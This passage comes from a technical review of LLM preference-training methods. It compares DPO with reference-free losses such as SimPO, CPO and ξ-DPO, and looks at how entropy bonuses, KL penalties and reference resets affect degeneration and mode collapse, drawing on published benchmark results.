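To find out why outputs got longer, Liu and colleagues measured how much DPO had changed each token's probability. Most probabilities changed little, but a few changed enormously. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end token lost the most probability. It lost more when β was lower, so outputs tended to get longer as β fell.

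Liu and colleagues then compared the end token's probability after preferred and rejected responses. The reference-free loss pushed this probability to more extreme values, but DPO produced a larger difference between the two kinds of response, so it better distinguished good places to stop from bad ones. These figures are averages over several values of β, not results at each loss's best setting, but they are consistent with the output lengths. They conclude that the KL constraint stabilises the model's behaviour. The likely reason is that the reference terms cancel gaps that come from length alone.

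A pretrained reference does not prevent degeneration when β is too small. Liu and colleagues repeated the DPO runs with Tulu 2 7B and with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model:

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 5.52 |
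| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | degenerate |

Many of these differences, particularly for Qwen2, are small enough to be due to chance, but the collapses are too large for that. For Tulu 2, the best setting was only four times the one at which the model collapsed.

The choice of β can also determine which method appears better. ORPO, which is also reference-free, had scored 14.7 on the public leaderboard with a comparable model, while Zephyr, a well-known DPO model trained at β = 0.1, had scored 13.42. At β = 0.01, DPO scored higher than ORPO. The leads are only one or two points, so the safest conclusion is that the two methods perform similarly.

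### SimPO and length normalisation

Meng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. SimPO scored higher than DPO in all four of their settings. In the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model themselves and then used the UltraFeedback pairs. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from a developer's finished chat model, had it write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small reward model to pick the best and worst. Output lengths in the table are apparently in characters.

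| Setting | DPO score | DPO length | SimPO score | SimPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 1,477 | 21.5 | 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 1,808 | 32.1 | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 1,585 | 22.0 | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 1,883 | 44.7 | 1,825 |

The result depended on averaging log-probabilities over tokens. When Meng and colleagues removed this length normalisation, SimPO's score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 in the Mistral Base setting and from 32.1 to 19.1 in the Mistral Instruct setting. Both reduced scores are below DPO's, and the models trained without normalisation produced long, repetitive text.

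Average length is a poor measure of this damage. Without normalisation, answers in the Base setting were 26% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 22% longer on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts. In the Instruct setting, they were 26% longer on Arena-Hard but 6% shorter on AlpacaEval 2, where the score still fell by 13 points.

Meng and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between a held-out response's length and its average log-probability per token. It was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, which was close to the SFT model's value. Training on summed log-probabilities had made tokens in long responses more probable than tokens in short ones, so the model tended to give the preferred response the lower average when it was the shorter of the pair. DPO's reference terms only partly corrected this distortion.

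The correlation does not predict answer length. DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO, but its answers were shorter in three of the four settings.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Poor tuning of DPO does not seem to explain the disagreement between the two studies. Meng and colleagues tried DPO with β at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, a range that includes the best value Liu and colleagues found for Mistral. They also searched over learning rates for each method. Their DPO model scored 15.1 in the Mistral Base setting, and Liu and colleagues' scored 16.25. Both studies used the same judge and preference data, and nearly the same starting models.

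The loss that sums log-probabilities without a reference also scored similarly in the two studies, at 12.84 and 11.9. On this model and these data, the order is consistent: SimPO at 21.5, DPO at 15 or 16, the summed reference-free loss at 12 or 13, and the SFT model at about 8. Liu and colleagues did not train a model with SimPO, so their conclusion that DPO is superior applies only to the losses they tested.

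This moves the question from whether a loss has a reference to whether it sums or averages token log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues later added length normalisation to DPO, which allows the reference and the normalisation to be varied separately. As shown earlier, SimPO with γ = 0 is equivalent to length-normalised DPO with a reference uniform over tokens.

| Loss | Log-probabilities | Pretrained reference | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
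|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | summed | yes | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO without normalisation | summed | no | 11.9 | 19.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | averaged | yes | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | averaged | no | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO | averaged | no | 21.5 | 32.1 |

With summed log-probabilities, the pretrained reference helped in both settings. With averaged log-probabilities, it helped by 4 points in the Base setting and hurt by 9 in the Instruct setting, and Arena-Hard scores moved in the same directions. In the Base setting, averaging alone brought DPO within half a point of SimPO, so SimPO's advantage there cannot come from dropping the reference.

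The data probably explain part of this pattern. Meng and colleagues report a strong length bias in the Base setting's pairs, whereas preferred and rejected responses in the Instruct setting had similar lengths, so normalisation had less to correct. This would explain why the Instruct setting showed no improvement, but not DPO's drop of five points. Some of that drop may be due to one unusually good DPO run, because a later paper lists DPO at only 20.3 in the same setting.

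SimPO's advantage also varies with the measure. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, DPO and SimPO scored the same in all four settings when GPT-4 was the judge. Meng and colleagues consider that benchmark too small to separate the methods. When they repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment with a stronger reward model choosing the pairs, SimPO led DPO by 53.7 to 48.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for answer length. Both had a raw win rate of 47.5, so SimPO's lead came entirely from the adjustment for its shorter answers.

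Preference training also lowered that SimPO model's accuracy on school maths problems from 78.5% to 57.4%, and on a broad knowledge test from 61.7% to 54.9%. Halving the learning rate kept maths accuracy at 77.0% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6. DPO did no better at preserving maths accuracy, despite its reference. On another version of the maths test, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.5% with DPO and to 55.7% with SimPO.

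Google's Gemma 2 9B did not have this problem. SimPO raised its score from 51.1 to 72.4 with almost no effect on maths, and DPO raised it to 67.8. Meng and colleagues entered the SimPO version in Chatbot Arena, where users' votes moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th. This is good evidence that people liked the result of reference-free training, but it doesn't show that they would have liked the DPO version less, since Meng and colleagues didn't enter it.

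### CPO and the supervised term

CPO adds a supervised term to the summed reference-free loss. It generally did worse than DPO on chat data, scoring 9.8 against DPO's 15.1 in the Mistral Base setting, 23.8 against 26.8 in Mistral Instruct and 28.9 against 40.3 in Llama 3 Instruct. Its answers were also longer than DPO's in those three settings, by 24%, 79% and 15% respectively. Meng and colleagues print conflicting CPO results for the fourth setting, but both are well below DPO's.

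Meng and colleagues remark that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. Their figures support this for Mistral Instruct, where the difference was 48% on AlpacaEval 2 and 51% on Arena-Hard, but in Mistral Base, CPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were slightly shorter than SimPO's. The scoring rule also matters a lot when judging CPO's Mistral Instruct model. It beat DPO by 28.8 to 24.9 on raw AlpacaEval 2 score and had the highest score of any method in that setting on Arena-Hard, which made no correction for length.

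CPO did much better at translation, its original task. Xu and colleagues trained their translation model, ALMA, on about 20,000 source sentences across ten language directions. Each sentence had translations by ALMA, GPT-4 and a person. They scored all three with two automatic quality metrics and used the best and worst as the preference pair. The table gives average test scores on KIWI-XXL, one of the two metrics.

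| Training | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| Supervised term alone | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with the supervised term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

Most of CPO's advantage over DPO came from the supervised term. Adding that term to DPO raised the score for translation from English by 2.7 points, and replacing the pretrained reference with a uniform one added another 1.0. By the conversion Xu and colleagues use, people would agree with the metric about a difference of 1.0 roughly three times in four. For translation into English, the choice of reference made no difference. DPO ran only at β = 0.1, which was too high for the chat models above, so better tuning might have closed the remaining gap.

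The second row of the table shows that the supervised term was not sufficient by itself. Xu and colleagues found that removing either term from CPO made translations worse. When they replaced the rejected translations with copies of the preferred ones that had words deleted and swapped, the score for translation from English fell to 83.13, little better than with no training. A model that already avoids broken sentences learns little from examples of them, which limits the value of adding nonsense to preference data as a substitute for a reference.

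Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training pairs and grade the results, so they also checked the CPO model in other ways. The model improved on a different metric too. Four bilingual raters compared it with the starting model on 400 Chinese sentences, giving it an average of 5.16 out of 6 and the starting model 4.86. The raters did not judge any DPO translations, so their scores support CPO as a whole but don't show whether its choice of reference helped.

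The supervised term had the opposite effect on chat. When Meng and colleagues added it to SimPO in the later Llama 3 experiment, the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 53.7 to 41.4. Accuracy on school maths rose from 55.7% to 64.1% because the term preserved a skill the model already had.

### Replacing the reference with a stronger model

If the reference matters mainly for the information it contains, a better model should make a better reference. Liu and colleagues tested this by running DPO on their usual starting models, with stronger chat models as the reference. The table gives the best score over several values of β.

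| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral 7B after training | Tulu 2 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Mistral 7B gained four points with a closely related Mistral model as its reference but nothing with Llama 3, a much better model. Tulu 2, which is built on Llama 2, scored 0.7 points higher with Llama 3 than with an ordinary reference. With the Mistral reference, it ended below its starting score and degenerated when β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained. That fits the Mistral result better than the Tulu 2 result, since Llama 3 differs from Tulu 2 in size and tokenizer, and the gain from using it was small.

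With a well-suited stronger reference, the best β was 1, about a hundred times higher than usual. Even at β = 10, Mistral 7B scored 18.74. At that setting, DPO stops training on a pair almost as soon as the policy's gap in log-probability matches the reference's, so the preference labels do very little except determine which way the gap is pushed. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from copying the reference's gaps, which means the reference acted as a teacher rather than an anchor to the model's starting point.

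The reference can also come from an earlier round of preference training. Liu and colleagues used their best DPO model as the reference and trained again from the original SFT model, which raised the score from 16.24 to 16.75. Pan and colleagues developed this into the two-stage method described earlier. In 2025 they tested it on 3B Llama 3.2 and 7B Qwen2.5 models, after tuning β and the learning rate for both DPO and SimPO. The second stage added an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. It improved on SimPO as well as DPO, so a pretrained reference can still improve results after reference-free training, provided the reference isn't the original SFT model.

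### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fan and colleagues published the most recent of these comparisons in 2026. It covers only finished chat models and includes both their own method, ξ-DPO, and Wu and colleagues' AlphaDPO.

| Model | DPO | CPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 29.6 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger reward model | 51.9 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
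| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

SimPO again beats DPO on every model. On raw scores, however, DPO is level or slightly ahead on every model except Mistral, where SimPO leads 32.1 to 17.9. The table may not be a fully independent replication. All 24 MT-Bench scores for the older methods and the SFT models in the Mistral and Llama 3 settings match those Meng and colleagues had published, so some of the baselines may have been copied rather than rerun.

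AlphaDPO brings a pretrained reference back into SimPO and gains between one and three points. It would be easy to count this as support for anchoring, but the reference enters with the opposite sign. With δ and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ as before, and leaving out length normalisation and a rescaling step, the quantities inside $\sigma$ are:

$$\text{DPO: }\ \beta\delta-\beta\delta_{\text{ref}}\qquad\qquad\text{AlphaDPO: }\ \beta\delta-\gamma-\alpha\beta(\delta-\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

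When the reference ranks a pair correctly, DPO gives the pair more weight, but AlphaDPO gives it less because a larger $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ lowers the target. AlphaDPO sets the widest target gaps for the pairs on which the policy has already moved furthest from the reference. Because of the signs, AlphaDPO does not match DPO when α is 1, although Wu and colleagues say it does. AlphaDPO's better scores show that the SFT model's probabilities contain something useful about individual pairs, but not that staying near the SFT model helps.

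ξ-DPO uses no reference model during training. It divides the gap in average log-probability by the combined size of the two averages, which gives a ratio between −1 and 1, and trains until that ratio reaches a target, ξ. Fan and colleagues choose ξ from the ratios that the starting model gives to the training pairs, usually at the 95th or the 99.9th percentile. The starting model therefore still influences the loss, through one number for the whole dataset instead of one for each pair.

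The results depend heavily on that number. With Llama 3 and the stronger reward model, raising the target from the 95th percentile to the 99.9th cut the score from 57.5 to 19.2, below the starting model's 24.0, and the text became repetitive. The pairs, the starting model and the rest of the loss had not changed. Reference-free training can thus produce degenerate text when the target is too high, much as DPO did when β was too small.

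Fan and colleagues also trained a 7B model to turn questions into database queries, and scored it by running the queries and checking the results instead of using a model as judge. Before preference training, 51.0% were correct. SimPO raised this to 68.7% and ξ-DPO to 69.0%. These gains cannot come from longer answers or a judge's stylistic preferences. However, they did not run DPO for comparison, so we don't know whether a pretrained reference would have done better.

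## Online experiments with entropy bonuses and KL penalties

In online training, the policy generates the responses it is trained on, so if it produces text that the reward model scores too highly, training makes that text more common. A KL penalty towards the SFT model discourages such text, but an entropy bonus treats it the same as ordinary text.

### Summarisation with Pythia models

Çağatan and Akgün made the most direct comparison, testing whether the entropy objective behind SimPO could replace the KL penalty online. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

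For a summary of $n$ tokens with reward-model score $r$, the two kinds of run maximised different totals:

$$\text{KL penalty: } r-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\qquad\qquad\text{Entropy bonus: } r-\frac{\beta}{n}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The KL runs used β = 0.05 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The entropy runs used six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and mostly lower learning rates, because the higher one failed.

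| Model | Entropy bonus, rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower rates | KL penalty, rate $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | overoptimised | stable at $10^{-7}$ | stable |
| 2.8B | overoptimised | overoptimised at $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$ | stable |
| 6.9B | overoptimised | stable at $10^{-7}$ | stable |

At 2.8B, every run with an entropy bonus overoptimised and none beat the SFT model, even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. At 1B, the runs with a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ improved on the SFT model, but a run with the entropy coefficient at zero did about as well, so the low learning rate kept those runs stable and the bonus added little.

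Çağatan and Akgün's explanation is that an entropy bonus provides no restoring force, so nothing in the objective pulls the policy back when it drifts away from the SFT model. Suppose a policy drifts into odd 50-token summaries to which it gives an average log-probability of −1 per token, while the SFT model gives them −5. The difference over the whole summary is 200, so a KL coefficient of 0.05 gives a penalty of 10 points of reward, which grows if the policy drifts further. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the bonus is 0.1, the same as for normal summaries written with equal confidence. If the policy also becomes less certain and its average log-probability falls to −3 per token, the bonus rises to 0.3.

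The strengths of the two terms are hard to compare because the KL coefficient multiplies a sum over tokens, while the entropy coefficient multiplies an average (to remove the incentive to write longer summaries). For a 53-token summary, even the largest entropy coefficient is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.009 on the sum, less than a fifth of the KL coefficient. The entropy runs therefore differed in both the strength and the kind of regularisation. A stronger bonus might not have helped, since it would have rewarded randomness more.

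### The clipping control and the sign-flip test

The instability might instead have come from the training algorithm. These runs used the clipping rule from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, normally 20%, from its value when the model generated the batch. Çağatan and Akgün tightened this limit to 0.01% for the 2.8B model. The KL divergence between successive policies still increased during training, and the model still overoptimised. Clipping compares each policy only with the one just before it, so small changes in the same direction can still add up to a large one.

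They also noticed that the entropy bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during overoptimised ones. The growth could be an effect of overoptimisation rather than a cause, since a policy that has begun to write strange text may become less certain. To test the bonus's effect, they reversed its sign so that training penalised entropy, and kept everything else the same.

At 1B, this prevented overoptimisation at the learning rate of $10^{-6}$, at which every entropy-bonus run had failed. A coefficient of 0.05 gave win rates close to those of KL-penalised training. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stopped the model from improving. These results are fairly good evidence that the bonus contributed to the failure at 1B.

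At 2.8B, no coefficient gave stable improvement, and the pattern reversed. The smallest coefficient stalled learning, while values of 0.1 or more led to overoptimisation. If the term only restrained the policy, a larger coefficient should have restrained it more at both sizes, so something else must have affected the 2.8B runs.

Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with only one random seed. They say they cannot rule out chance as the cause of one odd result, that the 6.9B model behaved like the 1B model and not like the 2.8B one. Chance is less likely to explain the overoptimisation at 2.8B, which happened at all six coefficients. They also note that they tested one task and one family of models, that they used a model to judge the summaries, and that their evidence for the mechanism is correlational. They tried to add a dialogue dataset but dropped it because they could not get DPO to beat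 the SFT model on it.

### Entropy bonuses in reasoning models

Entropy bonuses can ruin a model's output even when a program checks the answers and there is no learned reward model to exploit. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with an entropy coefficient of 0.005. By step 40, its next-token distribution was nearly uniform across the whole vocabulary, and it wrote meaningless strings. A coefficient of 0.001 did not have this effect. Of all these experiments, the failed run came closest to the optimum for a uniform reference.

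Jiang and colleagues blame the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses. Choosing evenly among ten sensible tokens gives an entropy of 2.3 nats, while choosing evenly among 150,000 tokens gives 11.9, so the bonus rewards noise about five times as much as varied sensible text. One strange token also puts the model in an unfamiliar context, where it is less certain about the next token.

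The objective Jiang and colleagues used still did not favour noise overall. It averaged entropy over the tokens of a response, so complete randomness could add at most 0.005 × 11.9, or 0.06, while a correct answer added 1. The trouble probably arises in training, which used a variant of GRPO. When the responses to a prompt are all right or all wrong, their rewards are equal, so only the entropy bonus changes the model.

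Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, describe the damage as a leak. Each step of generation has a few plausible next tokens and a vast number of invalid ones. An entropy bonus raises the probability of each invalid token by a tiny amount, but there are so many that the total can matter. If a share ε of the probability leaks to invalid tokens at each step, and one invalid token ruins a response, the chance that a response of $T$ tokens survives is

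$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With a leak of 0.1% per step, about 60% of 512-token responses contain no invalid token, but under 2% of 4,096-token responses do.

To test this, Huang and colleagues used PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, with different maximum response lengths. They trained it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the runs had a KL penalty, so the comparison is between an entropy bonus and no regularisation of either kind.

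On MATH, the two weaker entropy bonuses, with coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001, improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every bonus lowered it when the limit was 4,096 or more. On Countdown, the weaker bonuses helped at 32 tokens, but even the weakest no longer helped at 512. The strongest bonus, with a coefficient of 0.01, lowered Countdown accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, from plain PPO's 64.12% to almost zero.

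The formula fits these Countdown results reasonably well. Plain PPO's accuracy rose with the token limit, so it was at most 64.1% at 32 tokens, and a 30-point loss means at least 47% of its correct answers disappeared. Over 32 tokens, that requires a leak of about 2% per step. At the same rate, almost no 512-token response would avoid a bad token. The calculation is rough because responses can be shorter than the limit and a reasoning model can sometimes recover from a bad token.

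These large losses came from a bonus ten times stronger than the one Huang and colleagues consider best. In their main comparison, with a coefficient of 0.001, the ordinary entropy bonus made almost no difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row is for their method, which applies the bonus only to plausible tokens.

| Training | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
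|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.06 | 2.54 | 71.42 | 31.66 |
| PPO, no bonus | 57.04 | 64.12 | 73.52 | 72.38 |
| PPO, ordinary entropy bonus | 56.64 | 63.20 | 73.66 | 72.60 |
| PPO, bonus on plausible tokens only | 58.28 | 66.96 | 74.27 | 75.30 |

With 5,000 test questions, sampling error alone could explain most of the differences between the second and third rows. Jiang and colleagues also found little difference with their safer coefficient. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with the entropy bonus and 44.2% without it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have reported strong results both with and without entropy bonuses.

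### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

The method in the last row, trust region entropy (TRE), starts at each step with the smallest set of tokens that together have at least 99% of the probability. It rescales the probabilities within this set to sum to one and rewards the entropy of the resulting distribution. Tokens outside the set receive no bonus. If a single token has at least 99% of the probability, the bonus at that step is zero.

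TRE in effect changes the reference. The ordinary bonus pulls the model towards a uniform distribution over 150,000 tokens, whereas TRE includes only the few tokens to which a trained language model gives a high probability at that point. The reference therefore depends on a language model again, although training no longer needs a second copy of it. Xiao and colleagues made a similar compromise by using a pretrained model to decide where their entropy bonus should apply.

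Huang and colleagues say that the pretrained model determines which tokens are plausible, but their algorithm uses the current policy, which changes during training. The set of plausible tokens is sensible at first because the starting model is fluent. If the policy drifted into strange text, the set would drift with it. The method prevents the leak, but its bonus would not pull the policy back, and the Pythia runs had nothing to do that either.

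Widening the set made results worse, as the leak account predicts. The smaller model's Countdown accuracy fell from 66.96% to 65.7% when the set covered 99.9% of the probability instead of 99%. The method also raised the average reward on a chat task from 3.24 to 3.88, but that score came from a learned reward model. Huang and colleagues treated the score as the true objective and did not study reward hacking, so the gain may be partly due to overoptimisation.

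Jiang and colleagues use the starting model more directly. They also restrict the bonus to a set of likely tokens and apply it only at the positions where the model is least certain. They then penalise the squared difference between the current entropy and its value at the start of training, rather than maximising entropy. Compared with the ordinary bonus, this raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 46.1% and majority-vote accuracy over several answers from 49.2% to 54.6%. The anchor here is a single number, which sets a target for how uncertain the model should be but not for what it should write.

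### Training with β at zero and no bonus

Runs with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus usually fail differently, because nothing rewards randomness and the policy tends to become too certain. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, plain PPO with no reference policy raised the smaller model's Countdown accuracy from 2.5% to 64.1%. By the end, the model gave its most likely next token an average probability of about 0.99. On the chat task, where rewards varied continuously, that figure was about 0.88.

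In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compared several ways of preventing this loss of entropy in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. With GRPO and β at zero, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low. Three changes each slowed the fall: a KL penalty with β at 0.0001, a looser limit on how far training could raise a token's probability, and an entropy bonus that switched on and off to maintain a target level. The bonus needed careful tuning, so they chose the looser limit and the KL penalty. They think that dropping the penalty suits models that have not had supervised fine-tuning, but their model could already write coherent reasoning, and training without the penalty could damage that ability.

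*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a less typical case. When rewards came only at the end of a task, GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0) became less accurate during training, and a penalty with β = 0.04 stabilised it. But the models started from random weights, so they had no pretrained reference, and the penalty tied each update to the policy that had just generated the data. The result supports limiting the size of each update, but not staying near an SFT model.

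If a checking program gives every correct answer the same reward, a policy could in principle keep all of them. In the one-score model, though, the more common of two correct answers gains faster when training has no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general equation. For two outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, and advantages $a_i$ and $a_j$ (reward minus the current average),

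$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The paper says that collapse is inevitable and that this ratio grows exponentially, which overstates the speed of growth when outcomes are equally good. As failures become rare, the average reward approaches 1, the advantages approach zero and the ratio changes ever more slowly. The paper also says the equation holds whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty a developer uses, provided the objective remains expected return. But adding either term changes the objective, so the equation describes only training without them.

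### Mode collapse despite a penalty or a bonus

Experiments in the same paper suggest that the usual penalties are often too weak to prevent collapse. On HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have many valid answers, language models trained with GRPO and a KL penalty towards the pretrained model recovered only 9.5% to 31.6% of the valid answers, depending on the task. Keeping the KL penalty but dividing each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group raised recovery to between 43.9% and 90.0%. The division gives rare successes more weight.

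An entropy bonus also failed to balance two equally rewarded goals on a small grid, where 35 paths led to the first goal and seven to the second. Entropy is measured over paths, as it is over wordings in text, so the successful policy with the most entropy would spread evenly over all 42 paths and reach the first goal 83% of the time. The policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached it almost 100% of the time, although it had found both goals early in training.

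A small β limits the effect of a KL penalty. In Dymetman's toy model, the aim was to match the original model restricted to valid outputs. With a very small β, the trained policy would have had to move about 67% of its probability to match that distribution. Another policy of the same restricted type would have had to move only 37%, but training did not select it because it produced fewer valid outputs. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the reference to the policy, does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues find that both directions tend to specify concentrated targets when the penalty is weak and correct answers have equal rewards.

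Loss of variety can eventually reduce accuracy too. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Accuracy on a 2026 mathematics competition rose under every method and then fell abruptly. They attribute the fall to the models settling on one way of approaching problems. They also prove that no fixed KL penalty can always prevent this, because the best strategy takes nearly all the probability once its reward advantage is large enough relative to β. This follows from the formula for the optimum. The result does not apply to strategies with equal rewards, because the penalty preserves their relative odds. The paper's remedy prompts the model to try several strategies and balances how fast each one improves.

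### Moving the reference during training

Because a strong penalty towards a fixed reference limits improvement and a weak one permits collapse, some developers keep the penalty but replace the reference from time to time. In *Scaling Up RL*, the NVIDIA team trained their reasoning model in eight successive runs with β at 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's state. Extending the first run caused a sharp drop in scores on programming problems, but after a reset, the second run continued to improve with the same settings.

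They argue that a fixed reference eventually penalises useful changes and that the KL term comes to dominate the loss. This can happen even with a β of 0.0001 because their formula for estimating KL includes the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 90,000, which adds 9 to the loss after multiplication by β. Such tokens are rare in the policy's own samples, but a few could produce the sudden KL spikes they observed.

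The experiment cannot separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimiser, and later runs also changed the data, the rewards or the number of samples. The pretrained reference also did not prevent degenerate text. In the third run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers without producing the end token. The team solved this by penalising responses that did not end properly.

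The formula for the optimum shows what repeated resets do. Let $\pi_1$ be the starting model, and suppose each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset. The first round multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, the second multiplies the result by the same factor, and so on. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is also the optimum of a single round with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/k$, so resets weaken the original anchor without replacing it with a uniform one. In the earlier example of a good answer, a mediocre one and gibberish, five rounds at β = 1 give the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.2, so the good answer is still nine times as likely as the gibberish.

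In practice, how training approaches that optimum affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the first reference and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/k$ in round $k$, so both have the same optimum in every round. The schedule did better than a fixed $\beta$, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to each new reference keeping the policy near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round.

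*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) offers a related argument for variety. It proves that if training solves each round accurately enough, repeated resets preserve the starting model's coverage of good responses while the policy approaches the best possible reward. An exact solution with one fixed reference and a very small β would also preserve the odds between equally good responses. The advantage of resets must therefore come from splitting a hard optimisation problem into easier ones.

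The proof requires accurate solutions, and a reset after a bad round makes the damaged policy the new reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns against routine resets when the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities. It describes runs in which task reward rises steadily while the KL divergence grows without limit and scores on held-out tests fall. For such runs, it recommends keeping the original reference, raising β to at least 0.001 (ten times NVIDIA's value), and stopping training earlier.

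## What published training reports use

According to their technical reports, developers of open models mostly keep a pretrained reference and average log-probabilities over tokens during preference training. Many of them drop the KL penalty for reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

### DPO with averaged log-probabilities

The newest example is *Limite 1B*, from November 2026. Its developers start the policy and the frozen reference from the same "distilled soup" (an average of several models' weights) and train with length-normalised DPO at β = 5. For a 500-token response, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 with summed log-probabilities, the best DPO setting for Mistral 7B in the offline experiments.

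*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and β on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). To save memory, the researchers store the reference's log-probabilities before training. These take up about 0.2 megabytes for all 26,400 pairs, while a copy of the model would take up about 14 gigabytes. Lambert estimates that this method halves peak memory use.

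Liquid AI also set β to 5 in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of length-normalised losses that all use a reference. One of them is length-normalised DPO with an optional margin, which would become SimPO if the reference were uniform over tokens. Another, APO-zero, scores the two responses separately and maximises

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

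APO-zero would not work with a reference that is uniform over tokens. When the policy starts equal to the reference, both arguments of σ are zero, where the function is steepest. With a uniform reference over 50,000 tokens and an average log-probability of −1 per token, both arguments would start at about 49. σ is so flat there that the model would learn almost nothing.

Ai2 used DPO for *Olmo 3* (2025) because of how the model responded to its training data. Further supervised training on answers from Qwen3 32B, another open model, harmed the version of Olmo that reasons before answering. The same kind of answers helped when Ai2 paired them with worse answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained on the contrast. A supervised term like the one in CPO would have reintroduced the harmful supervised training. Ai2 also found that stopping early was important, so it tuned the number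 of pairs.

### The comparison behind Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on an earlier set of chat models, compares several methods. All runs started from the same early SFT model and used UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, instruction following, chat and safety.

| Method | Settings tried | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.7 | 55.7 |
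| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
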